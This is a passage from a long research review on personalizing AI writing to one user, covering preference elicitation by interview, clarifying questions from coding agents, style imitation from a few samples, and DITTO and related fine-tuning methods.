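Some gaps also arise because groups disagree. Spangher and colleagues studied which posts moderators removed from four Reddit communities devoted to books, television and horror stories. When they weighed the criteria the same way for all four, the AUC was 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. Fitting the same criteria to each community separately raised the AUC from 0.606 to between 0.696 and 0.837. Each community's standards were fairly easy to express, but they differed from one community to another. Separate fitting did not close the gap in eight other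 tasks, so disagreement explains only some of the gaps.

### What optimizing stated criteria loses

A gap in prediction matters in practice if a system uses the criteria to choose what the user sees. Spangher and colleagues first tested this on sets of human-written texts that competed for the same recognition, such as answers to one question. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model's top choice matched the human choice more often than the criteria's top choice did. When the two disagreed, the full model was right 4.4 times as often about which papers would be highly cited, and 1.5 times as often about Reddit stories.

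They then looked for a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people start optimizing for it. For each writing prompt or question, they generated 18 responses using three language models and six sets of instructions, and mixed in human responses. On average, the full model's top choice ranked around the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the criteria's top choice ranked only around the 60th percentile by the full model. Choosing by the stated criteria therefore gave up more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full model gave up of the stated criteria.

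For a prompt asking for a story about a necromancer, the criteria favored a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had rising stakes, while the full model favored a first-person account with no dialogue. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria gave more weight than the full model to escalation, payoff and dialogue, and less to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. If Mara has an agent write 20 drafts and keep the one that best satisfies her written rules, she could lose some of the voice she couldn't describe.

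The evidence for this loss is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Spangher and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the generated texts. They used the full model's scores instead, which may be inaccurate for machine-written prose. They also only selected among finished texts, and left training a model against the criteria to future work, although AI companies often use such rubrics for training.

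### From many judges to one editor

Spangher and colleagues measured a difference between two kinds of prediction. They do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, but they tested other explanations for the difference, such as too few criteria, weak judges and misleading cues. Their definition of preference has four parts: what programs can check, what words can express, what people share but criteria don't capture, and a remainder of noise and personal preference. Mara's individual taste falls into the remainder, which the study does not analyze.

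The full model seemed to learn a shared standard rather than the tastes of particular people. On a mathematics site where users offer bounties for good answers, its lead over the criteria was 0.029 for users whose earlier decisions were in its training data and 0.032 for users who were not in that data. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins places collective knowledge in society rather than in any one person, and treats individuals as drawing on it. Some of Mara's judgement may be of this kind, though not her particular dry amusement. A model could learn what editors generally consider newsworthy from other editors' decisions, and the homepage results suggest that criteria can express most of it.

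Another problem is that the 57% share for Reddit stories required 144 criteria. With eight, which is closer to what an editor might write down, the AUC was 0.607 and the share was 37%. Mara could not simply paste the longer list into a prompt, because models follow each rule less reliably when there are many, as Yang and colleagues found. Training a model on her judgements would avoid the list but might take more judgements than she has. In two tasks about bounties for answers, the full model trained on an eighth of the data, still more than 2,000 answers, had no detectable lead over the criteria after correction for misleading cues.

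One editor may be more consistent than thousands of strangers, in which case a model could learn her taste from far fewer examples. Testing this requires experiments with individuals rather than averages over crowds. In these experiments, a model questions people, imitates a few samples of their work or trains on an author's complete works.

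## Experiments in which the model interviews the user

Mara doesn't know which of her requirements the agent is missing, but the agent can ask her. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) and ran the experiment that established it. A language model asks a person questions in ordinary language, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and then uses the transcript to predict the person's judgements.

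Earlier methods let the user answer freely or had the program choose the questions, but not both. Mara can write anything in a prompt, but nobody points out what she has left out. In active learning, an older machine-learning method, a program chooses what to ask next, but the user can only label examples from a fixed collection.

Li and colleagues describe a good interview as one that keeps this sum small, on average over users:

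α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is everything the user has told the model, and C(s) is the effort it took her, measured for instance in words typed. Her own judgements are f, the model's predictions from s are f̂(s), and A is the average disagreement between the two. The weights α and β set how much effort a given improvement is worth. If Mara counts a minute of questions as 1 and a percentage point of disagreement as 0.5, a five-minute interview is worthwhile only if it removes more than ten points.

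The model in the experiments never calculated this sum. Li and colleagues told it to ask whatever would reveal the most, and limited every method to five minutes so that they could compare agreement at a similar cost. They tried three kinds of question:

- **Invented cases.** The model makes up an example for the user to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine that she might want to read. This can raise situations she hadn't thought of.
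- **Yes-or-no questions.** One example was "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" These cover more ground than a single case and are easy to answer.
- **Open-ended questions.** The model might ask what her hobbies are and why she likes them. The answers can contain almost anything, but they take more thought.

### What five minutes of questions achieved

The experiments had 388 participants, about 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject. Li and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 was both interviewer and predictor. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. For the article task, two further groups labelled real news items, which a program picked at random for one group and from 15 clusters of similar articles for the other.

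Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues recalculated this score for each minute of the interview and measured the area under the curve of improvement, so methods that reached the same level sooner did better.

| What the model predicted | New cases | Interview compared with no information | Open-ended questions compared with a written prompt |
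|---|---|---|---|
| Which articles a person would read | 16 | Significant gain from all three kinds of question | Significantly better |
| When stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable | 28 | Significant gain from all three kinds | About the same |
| Which email addresses look valid | 54 | Significant gain only from invented cases | Significantly better |

In the article task, open-ended questions also beat both kinds of labelling. The email result is less impressive, because written prompts in that task did slightly worse than giving the model no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

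The interviews' advantage was partly speed. In the conference version, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report that the interviews were usually still ahead after five minutes, but not always by a statistically significant margin. The gains came early and then levelled off, so a longer interview of the same kind might not have helped.

They also repeated parts of the experiment with other models. When GPT-4o made predictions from the original transcripts, open-ended questions still led for articles but fell behind for email addresses. GPT-4o gave stray answers too much weight. For example, one participant had answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a period after the @ sign, perhaps meaning that it was optional. GPT-4o predicted that this person would reject user@domain.edu, while the older GPT-4 correctly predicted that they would accept it.

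Mixtral, an open model, performed about as well as GPT-4 on articles, but it tended to get stuck on one topic. After a participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether running builds resilience for emergencies. The experiment shows that an interview can draw out preferences that people leave out of a prompt, but the models tested are all old, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models interview people.

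### What the questions cost the user

Participants rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt on a scale from 1 to 7, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. Writing a prompt also gave people false confidence that they had covered their preferences. Their average rating of how well they had done so fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in the article task once they had seen the test cases, and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the bread question.

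But these people were paid to answer questions and had no other task. If the agent interrupts Mara while she is checking a quotation, she also has to find her place again, and the ratings don't measure that effort.

Questions can also make people less careful in checking the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each participant then received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. One let the person install the lock, as they wished, but had it arriving in two weeks instead of one. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout.

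| Average result | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more recommendations, which was partly reasonable because theirs reflected their answers, while the other group's were picked at random. But they accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the error concerned something they had just been asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They pointed out the error 23% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. Feeling understood on a topic seems to have made them check it less. If the agent asks Mara which study should lead the issue, she should still check that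 the lead item meets her word limit.

### Asking about preferences that don't exist yet

An interviewer may ask about something the user has never considered. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, had 25 people imagine buying a sweater and asked them about ten of its features. For each feature, people could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody stated a preference for all ten right away. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study counted any written preference, so it doesn't show whether these new preferences would have lasted until the person wore the sweater.

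Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test with simulated users who could state some preferences right away but needed examples or explanations to form others. Each model could talk with the shopper for up to five turns before recommending five items, and the shopper chose one. None of the five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any product category. Sonnet found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences, but only 27.6% of shoppers ended up with it after a conversation, so searching was not the main difficulty.

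The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but never volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The exact figures depend on the rules Saracay and colleagues derived from purchase and rating histories to decide which features need explaining, and newer models may do better. Still, the result suggests that when Mara has no view on something, such as how to handle unreviewed studies, the agent should show her two treatments of the same story instead of asking for her policy.

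Evidence from people doing creative work is more limited. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) tested a small model trained to help users discover what they want. The 75 participants wrote a story, poem or personal essay. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the same model without this training and 72% for a version that was only prompted. Users of the trained model also spent less time. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

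A model that helps people form preferences can also steer those preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when told a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate", though both mean the same thing. Similarly, Mara may answer differently if an agent asks whether to "simplify" a paragraph than if it asks whether to "remove the detail".

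To check whether the interviews had steered people's judgements, Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people the model had interviewed with those of people who had written a prompt. The share saying yes to each case was similar in both groups. This makes a large, uniform push unlikely, but the averages would hide opposite shifts that cancelled out. The check also covered only judgements made minutes later, on topics where the model had no reason to favor an answer.

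### Agents that ask before writing code

Programmers often give agents vague requests, and a wrong guess can spread through many files before anyone notices. To test whether agents ask for clarification in time, researchers remove information from complete tasks. *ClarEval* (2026), for instance, removes a task's goal, drops a constraint or replaces a precise term with a vague one, so the testers know what the agent should ask about.

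Agents that decide for themselves when to ask the user questions often miss necessary ones, according to *CONTRA* (2026). ClarifyGPT, an older method, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks the user about differences in how they behave, which produces many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* is designed to keep only questions whose answers would change the program. With agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models, it balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the other methods tested.

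Developers can also instruct an agent how to ask. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent questions a simulated client before building software. Its instructions are to inspect the existing files first, raise one decision at a time, avoid a generic questionnaire, and treat what the existing code does as evidence, but not proof, of what the client wants. An agent working for Mara could likewise read the last few issues before asking about length, though an issue that ran long might have been a mistake.

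Real programmers seem willing to answer more questions than some models ask. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience worked with agents on software problems. They judged the number of questions from a specially trained model to be about right in 79% of cases, and often criticised GPT-5 for asking too few. The trained model also asked more questions that took real effort to answer, which users noticed. Its training relied partly on estimates of effort that did not fully match what people felt.

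Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines everyday use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Across about 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When users interrupted the agent, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), so it had evidently not obtained everything it needed by asking. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

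### Questions that pay off later

The interviewing models and coding agents described so far ask questions to do the current task well. An agent that remembers answers can also ask for the sake of later tasks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that doesn't know which airplane seat a user prefers. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, because asking would mean a net loss of 0.10 each time. But over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20, so asking once and saving the answer is better than never asking.

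The value-of-information rule of Dong and colleagues counts only what an answer adds to the task at hand. Wang and colleagues offer their own measure as a complement to such rules, and it counts what the answer adds to later tasks:

value of asking = expected gain over all future tasks − cost of asking

The agent lists preferences it doesn't know, estimates how often each kind of task will come up, and uses sample tasks to work out how much better its choices would be if it knew each answer. It then asks the questions that offer the most benefit relative to the user's effort and the risk of disclosing something private, up to a limit per session.

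Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated users who booked travel, ordered meals, shopped and scheduled meetings. Each task received a score between 0 and 1. The table shows average scores for 180 users over ten tasks, after subtracting a penalty for asking questions.

| Rule for asking | Questions per user | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything unknown | 13.5 | 4.92 |
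| Ask what a language model ranks as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Ask if the answer helps enough with the current task | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Ask if the answer helps enough over future tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Perfect knowledge of answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.06 |

Asking too many questions was worse than asking none. A language model that chose questions by how important they seemed asked about every unknown detail that had no effect on any task, such as a favorite color. Considering future tasks worked only slightly better than considering the current one, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

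The benefit was clearer for users with preferences that were worth asking about only if the answer would be reused. Over 20 tasks, these made up 198 of the 576 missing preferences worth asking about. The rule based only on the current task uncovered 10 of them, and the forward-looking rule uncovered 159. But the net score for users with such preferences rose by only about 2%. With perfect knowledge, the best strategy asked about only 89 of the 198, so the forward-looking rule asked too often. That strategy also never needed to ask before a preference first became relevant. Mara's agent could therefore wait until the first obituary to ask how she wants obituaries written, if it saves the answer. Agents sometimes ask again about things users have already settled, which would cancel the benefit of saving the answer.

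These simulated users always answered correctly and never changed their minds, and Wang and colleagues set the penalty for asking them questions. The GATE participants were real people, but they answered for five minutes and judged the test cases immediately afterwards. Neither experiment can show whether Mara would still answer carefully in the twentieth week, or whether her answer from March would still be right in September. A short session also can't reveal the slower effects of working with an agent, such as an editor getting used to the agent's suggestions and coming to prefer them.

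GATE also tested only whether a model could predict a person's yes-or-no judgements, which is easier than writing something that person would be happy to publish. An interviewer can find out that Mara likes a dry tone, but she would struggle to explain how she achieves it. She could instead paste in a few paragraphs written in that tone.

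## Experiments with a handful of writing samples

Suppose Mara pastes three past issues above her request. The model now has a couple of thousand words of her prose, and it has to separate her habits from the news of those weeks. If every issue opens with a one-line greeting, runs to four items and ends with corrections, the new draft will very likely do the same, but her dry tone is harder to reproduce.

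### What a model can copy from three or five samples

In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) had language models profile an author's style from four writing samples. Each profile covered 28 features, from recurring words to the use of headings, with quoted evidence for each. One profile, drawn from four research abstracts, correctly predicted the order of argument (problem, method, evaluation, results) and the phrase "In this paper" in a fifth abstract that the model had not seen. It also predicted an average sentence length of 24 words, close to the actual 25.5. But it was wrong about pronouns, describing an impersonal writer when the author wrote "we propose" and "we derive" in the fifth abstract.

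Patel and colleagues then had three models write research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts from such profiles, without the samples. In all 27 comparisons, these drafts shared less wording with the author's real text than drafts written directly from the samples. An AI judge also rated the profile-based drafts lower on word choice in all nine combinations of model and task, but higher on formatting in six.

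A format holds in every sample, so a model can learn it from one or two samples and follow it with a single decision. Sentence rhythm depends on how often a writer uses sentences of different lengths. A writer whose sentences all run to about 24 words has the same average as one who alternates between 8 and 40. To copy the second writer, a model has to get the mix right over dozens of sentences, while its training favors phrasing that other people rated highly. Three issues may also be too few to show whether Mara usually writes short sentences or used them to suit a story about an earthquake.

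Mara should therefore paste in the issues themselves and keep written rules for things like layout. In the full method of Patel and colleagues, a model writes a draft from the samples and then revises it twice against the profile. This method beat supplying the samples alone in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2% on average. A single instruction did almost as well. It told the model to work out the author's habits silently, write a draft and check it against the samples, and Mara could add it to her prompt.

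### Two tests on ordinary writers

Models can often imitate famous authors because their training data contains so much by and about them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto et al., 2025) instead tested how well models imitate ordinary people, using emails, blogs, forum posts and news articles by more than 400 of them. GPT-4.1 summarized a text by one person, and another model wrote its own version from the summary and five randomly chosen samples of that person's writing. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) each wrote more than 40,000 versions this way.

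They scored the imitations in four ways:

- **Attribution.** A program trained on the real texts lists the five likeliest authors from 50 to 150 candidates. The imitation succeeds if the right person is on the list.
- **Verification.** A second program decides whether the imitation and the original have the same author.
- **Style profile.** A formula measures how far the imitation lies from the author's usual vocabulary, grammar and other countable habits.
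- **AI detection.** A commercial detector, GPTZero, classifies the text as human or machine-written.

GPT-4o's results show how much depends on the kind of text:

| Kind of text | Right author in top five, no samples | Right author in top five, five samples | Verified as same author, five samples | Classified as human, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 83.9% | 86.6% | 95.3% | 0.1% |
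| Emails | 28.6% | 59.7% | 96.2% | 16.9% |
| Forum posts | 18.8% | 27.1% | 63.7% | 0.7% |
| Blogs | 17.2% | 39.4% | 19.4% | 0.5% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence that the models imitated style. Reporters cover distinct subjects, so the summary alone was usually enough to identify the right person, and the samples added less than three points. Samples helped most with emails. Blogs and forum posts, where people write more informally, remained difficult. Mara's newsletter has the structure of news and the voice of a blog, so a draft could match her layout and still miss her humor. The detection scores are harder to interpret, because GPTZero classified 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails as human, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector is tuned to catch GPT models.

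Scores changed little between two and ten samples. Samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse, cutting it from 69% to 36% for emails (averaged over three models), perhaps because they showed less of the author's range. Patel and colleagues instead found that the most relevant samples beat random ones in every comparison, but they measured word overlap with the real text, which rewards getting the content right. To convey her voice, Mara should probably choose issues on varied subjects. She could also write the opening herself. When Wang and colleagues supplied up to 50 words of the real text, GPTZero classified more of the continuations as human in all four genres.

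Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested newer models in December 2025 and January 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2, and the standard and Pro versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They chose the 100 Amazon reviewers whose reviews were most alike in style, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. They measured the distance between texts with LUAR, an authorship model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. They counted an imitation as successful if it came within 0.265 of the samples.

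Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%, Grok in 1.5% and the other three in none. But Gemini copied from the samples. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with them, compared with 58 matches among the reviewers' own texts. It also reused one reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", with "fitbit" replaced by "the developers". Explicitly telling it not to copy reduced the matches only to 690. Most of the other models reused fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did. People repeat their favorite expressions, so a model that avoids all repetition loses part of their style.

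The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because being among the five likeliest authors is a much looser standard than falling within a fixed distance. The later study's low scores therefore do not mean that newer models imitate worse. In that study, five of the six models imitated an author more closely when that author's reviews were more alike, while having an unusual style made no consistent difference. Each reviewer's texts covered different products, so the advice for Mara is to pick issues that sound alike but cover different stories.

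### DITTO: training on fewer than ten examples

If samples in the prompt don't displace a model's own habits, further training might. Training on preferences usually takes thousands of comparisons, which no single user will supply. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, found a way to generate the comparisons from fewer than ten demonstrations. Their method, DITTO (Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization), assumes that the user's own text is better than anything the model writes for the same request. Suppose Mara supplies seven past issues, each with a request that could have produced it:

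1. The system fine-tunes the model briefly on the seven issues and stops before the model memorizes them.
2. The model writes ten drafts for each request, 70 in all.
3. The system pairs texts written for the same request and marks one of each pair as better. Mara's issue beats every draft, and a later draft beats an earlier one.
4. Training on these pairs makes the better texts more probable and the worse ones less probable.
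5. The updated model writes 70 new drafts, and the process repeats from step 3.

The first round has only Mara's issues and one set of drafts. After that, in a batch of 24 pairs, about 17 (70%) compare one of her issues with one of the newest drafts, 5 (20%) compare one of her issues with a draft from an earlier round, and 2 (10%) compare a later draft with an earlier one.

For step 4, Shaikh and colleagues used the loss function of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method of training on pairs. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity small, on average over the pairs:

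loss = −log σ( α · log[π(better) / π_ref(better)] − α · log[π(worse) / π_ref(worse)] )

Here π(better) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the better text, given the request. The probability π_ref comes from the model as it was after step 1, which stays fixed and keeps the new model from drifting too far. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) comes from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. The parameter α, set to 0.05 in these experiments, controls how strongly the difference counts.

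In the week of the mouse study, Mara's issue began "The mice are doing well", and one of the model's first drafts began "In a groundbreaking study". Before training on pairs, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes Mara's issue about 22,000 times as probable as before and the draft 22,000 times less probable, the logarithms become 10 and −10, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Factors this large require only small changes per word, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. In an 800-word issue, a rise of about 1.3% in each word's probability is enough.

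A single pair cannot show which difference matters. But if "groundbreaking" appears in many losing drafts and never in Mara's issues, the model will become less likely to use it. The next drafts may avoid the word but end every item with a tidy moral, and the second round will then start to make those endings less likely too.

### How well DITTO worked

Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on seven texts by each of 20 authors. Ten were students who had written emails and blog posts, and ten had written news articles. GPT-4 then compared pairs of outputs and chose the one closer to a text the author had written.

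They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them doctoral students used to prompting. Each participant chose four email tasks and provided two demonstrations for each of two tasks, often by editing a GPT-4 draft, of which they changed nearly half on average. Participants then compared emails for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them, making 320 choices in all. The table shows how often each method won its comparisons.

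| Method | Students' writing, GPT-4 as judge | News, GPT-4 as judge | Emails, the users as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with samples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user refined | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the request alone | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

Overall, DITTO's win rate was 19 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. Its lead over GPT-4 with samples was not statistically significant for the students' writing. In the email study, even people who were good at prompting got slightly worse results from describing what they wanted than from pasting in four examples.

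The first few demonstrations mattered most. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5%, three by 12% and seven by only 15%. Demonstrations were also far more efficient than ratings in a test with one of the researchers, who chose between drafts in 500 pairs. Training on those choices still did not match DITTO with four demonstrations. Spangher and colleagues needed thousands of judgements to learn a crowd's taste, but learning how one person writes emails seems to take much less data, perhaps because every sentence of a demonstration is evidence of that person's style.

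Plain fine-tuning makes the user's text more probable but never shows the model what to stop doing. With seven texts, the model also soon begins to memorize them. DITTO uses the model's own drafts as counterexamples and generates new ones each round. With ten drafts per request and four rounds, Mara's seven issues yield 280 pairs of her text and a draft, plus thousands of pairs of a later draft and an earlier one.

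Shaikh and colleagues checked these explanations by removing or changing parts of the method. On the students' writing, the full version won 70.1% of comparisons in this test. The win rate fell to 57.3% when the model wrote all its drafts at the start, to 63.6% without the pairs that compared the user's text with older drafts, and to 68.1% without the pairs that compared drafts with each other. Updating the reference model every round, as the earlier method SPIN does, reduced it to 45.8%. They also proved that such training can, under certain conditions, produce text the user likes better than the demonstrations, whereas plain fine-tuning only imitates them.

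Training with this method took 15 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 2 for plain fine-tuning, and it requires a model whose parameters the user or provider can change. The trained model also lost general skills. For one author, its success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 31% to 13%, though sending such requests to the original model avoided the loss. The method would also treat a rushed issue as better than every draft, so Mara has to choose her seven issues carefully.

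### Methods since DITTO

Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed for personal training. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fine-tuning on an author's texts would change the model's next-word predictions, and applies that change while the model writes, without altering its parameters. The method measures how far the model's predictions are from the author's actual words, then works out how correcting those errors should change its predictions for the new text. On paper titles, news headlines and tweets, it matched or slightly beat fine-tuning on average, and both did better than putting five excerpts in the prompt. In one comparison, it came close to fine-tuning with less than 7% of the computation. However, the texts were short and the score counted words shared with what the author wrote, so the results are weak evidence of how well the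 method would reproduce the voice of a whole newsletter.

*Small Is Enough* (2026) instead trains a small add-on for each user, which rewrites AI-edited text in that user's style. Mara could have any model draft the issue, then run the draft through her add-on.

DITTO's lead over prompting may have changed, since the GPT-4 in those comparisons dates from June 2023. Gupta and Ishihara's results suggest that models still imitated other writers imperfectly in January 2026. A simple classifier correctly identified a review's writer, either a human or one of six models, 87% of the time, even though every model was imitating someone else's writing.

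### Whether the author would accept the result

Most of these results depend on AI judgments of writing style. When Shaikh and colleagues tested their GPT-4 judge on real texts, it could tell an author's writing from another student's on the same subject 82% of the time, and from GPT-4's ordinary output 99% of the time. A method could therefore win many comparisons just by sounding less like GPT-4, without sounding much like the author. The AI judges in *Small Is Enough* rated only how machine-written a text seemed, and the paper states that this does not measure similarity to the user.

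Different measures can also disagree sharply. In follow-up tests by Wang and colleagues, the verification program accepted only 19% of the imitated blog posts, but 83% of the imitations came closest to the right author's style profile, about the same share as for the bloggers' real posts. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that style measures and AI judges had trouble distinguishing a model's personalized text from its generic text, and did little better than chance on emails and Reddit posts. AI judges do better with styles that have a name. In *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026), their average scores for styles such as "concise" and "critical" had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human raters. But far fewer people can recognize Mara's style than can recognize a concise text.

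In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, and wrote other personal texts unaided. They then rated how well each text captured their style. The correlation between their ratings and scores from LUAR, the kind of authorship model that Gupta and Ishihara used, was only 0.24. By LUAR's measure, the edited drafts were still closer to AI writing than to the person's own, but the writers considered them just as representative of their style as what they had written alone.

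Baumler and colleagues leave open whether the writers overlooked traces of the AI or the program measured features the writers didn't care about. The texts also contained invented details and weren't sent to anyone, so the writers may have been easier to satisfy than someone about to read out real vows. Matching someone's style can still make them more willing to use AI text. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), suggestions adapted to a short writing sample strengthened people's sense that the text was theirs and led them to use somewhat more of the AI's wording.

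Readers may judge an imitation more strictly than the author does. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an experiment called IMPersona, in which people chatted with models that were impersonating someone they knew. Even large models did not imitate a person's style well when given that person's messages as examples in their context. The best predictors of whether someone would detect an imitation were how often the pair texted each other and previous use of AI. Mara's retired astronomer might notice something that doesn't sound like her, even if she missed it.

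Of the studies described here, DITTO's email study comes closest to testing what Mara would want to know, because the people who supplied the demonstrations also judged the results. But they only chose the better of two emails, and might not have sent either. Each person also supplied just four demonstrations, far less writing than an established author could.

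## Experiments with whole collections: an author's complete works and sets of images

A novelist with ten published books can give a model far more than a handful of samples. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how much the extra material helps in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, comparing models that had 20 excerpts by an author in their context with models fine-tuned on everything the author had published.

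### Imitating fifty authors

The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programs. For each author, three of these writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. Their instructions included 20 excerpts, a description of the style prepared with doctoral students of literature, and a detailed outline of a real passage by the author. The writers had no deadline and earned $75 per passage.

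GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with no further training. For the second test, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each one:

1. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words that could stand alone.
2. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage.
3. They trained the author's copy of the model on the results, with the description as the request and the author's passage as the answer.
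4. The trained copy wrote one new passage from the outline that the human writers had used.

This method, called instruction back-translation, gives the model many examples of how one author turns a plain account of events into prose. Mara could prepare her archive the same way by pairing a bare summary of each study with the item she published about it. To keep the test fair, Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded the original passage for each test outline from the training data. They also checked that the new passages copied nothing word for word.

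Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they picked the better-written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and picked the closer match. Each pair was judged by about 20 college-educated general readers and three of the expert writers, who never judged their own work. The experts and 516 general readers made 10,920 judgements in total.

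### What the readers preferred

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI passage, the odds ratio here is:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p]

A value of 1 means that readers chose both kinds of passage equally often, and a value below 1 means that they favored the human writers. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74 / 0.26, or 2.85. The odds for the human passage are 0.35, so the ratio is about 8. An odds ratio of 8 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about three times in four, rather than eight times in nine.

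| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Prompted models: share choosing AI | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Fine-tuned models: share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

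The shares for the fine-tuned models come from the study, and those for the prompted models are calculated from the formula. Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions, though their preference for the AI's writing quality was modest. General readers already liked the prompted models' prose better than the human writers', and saw no significant difference in style.

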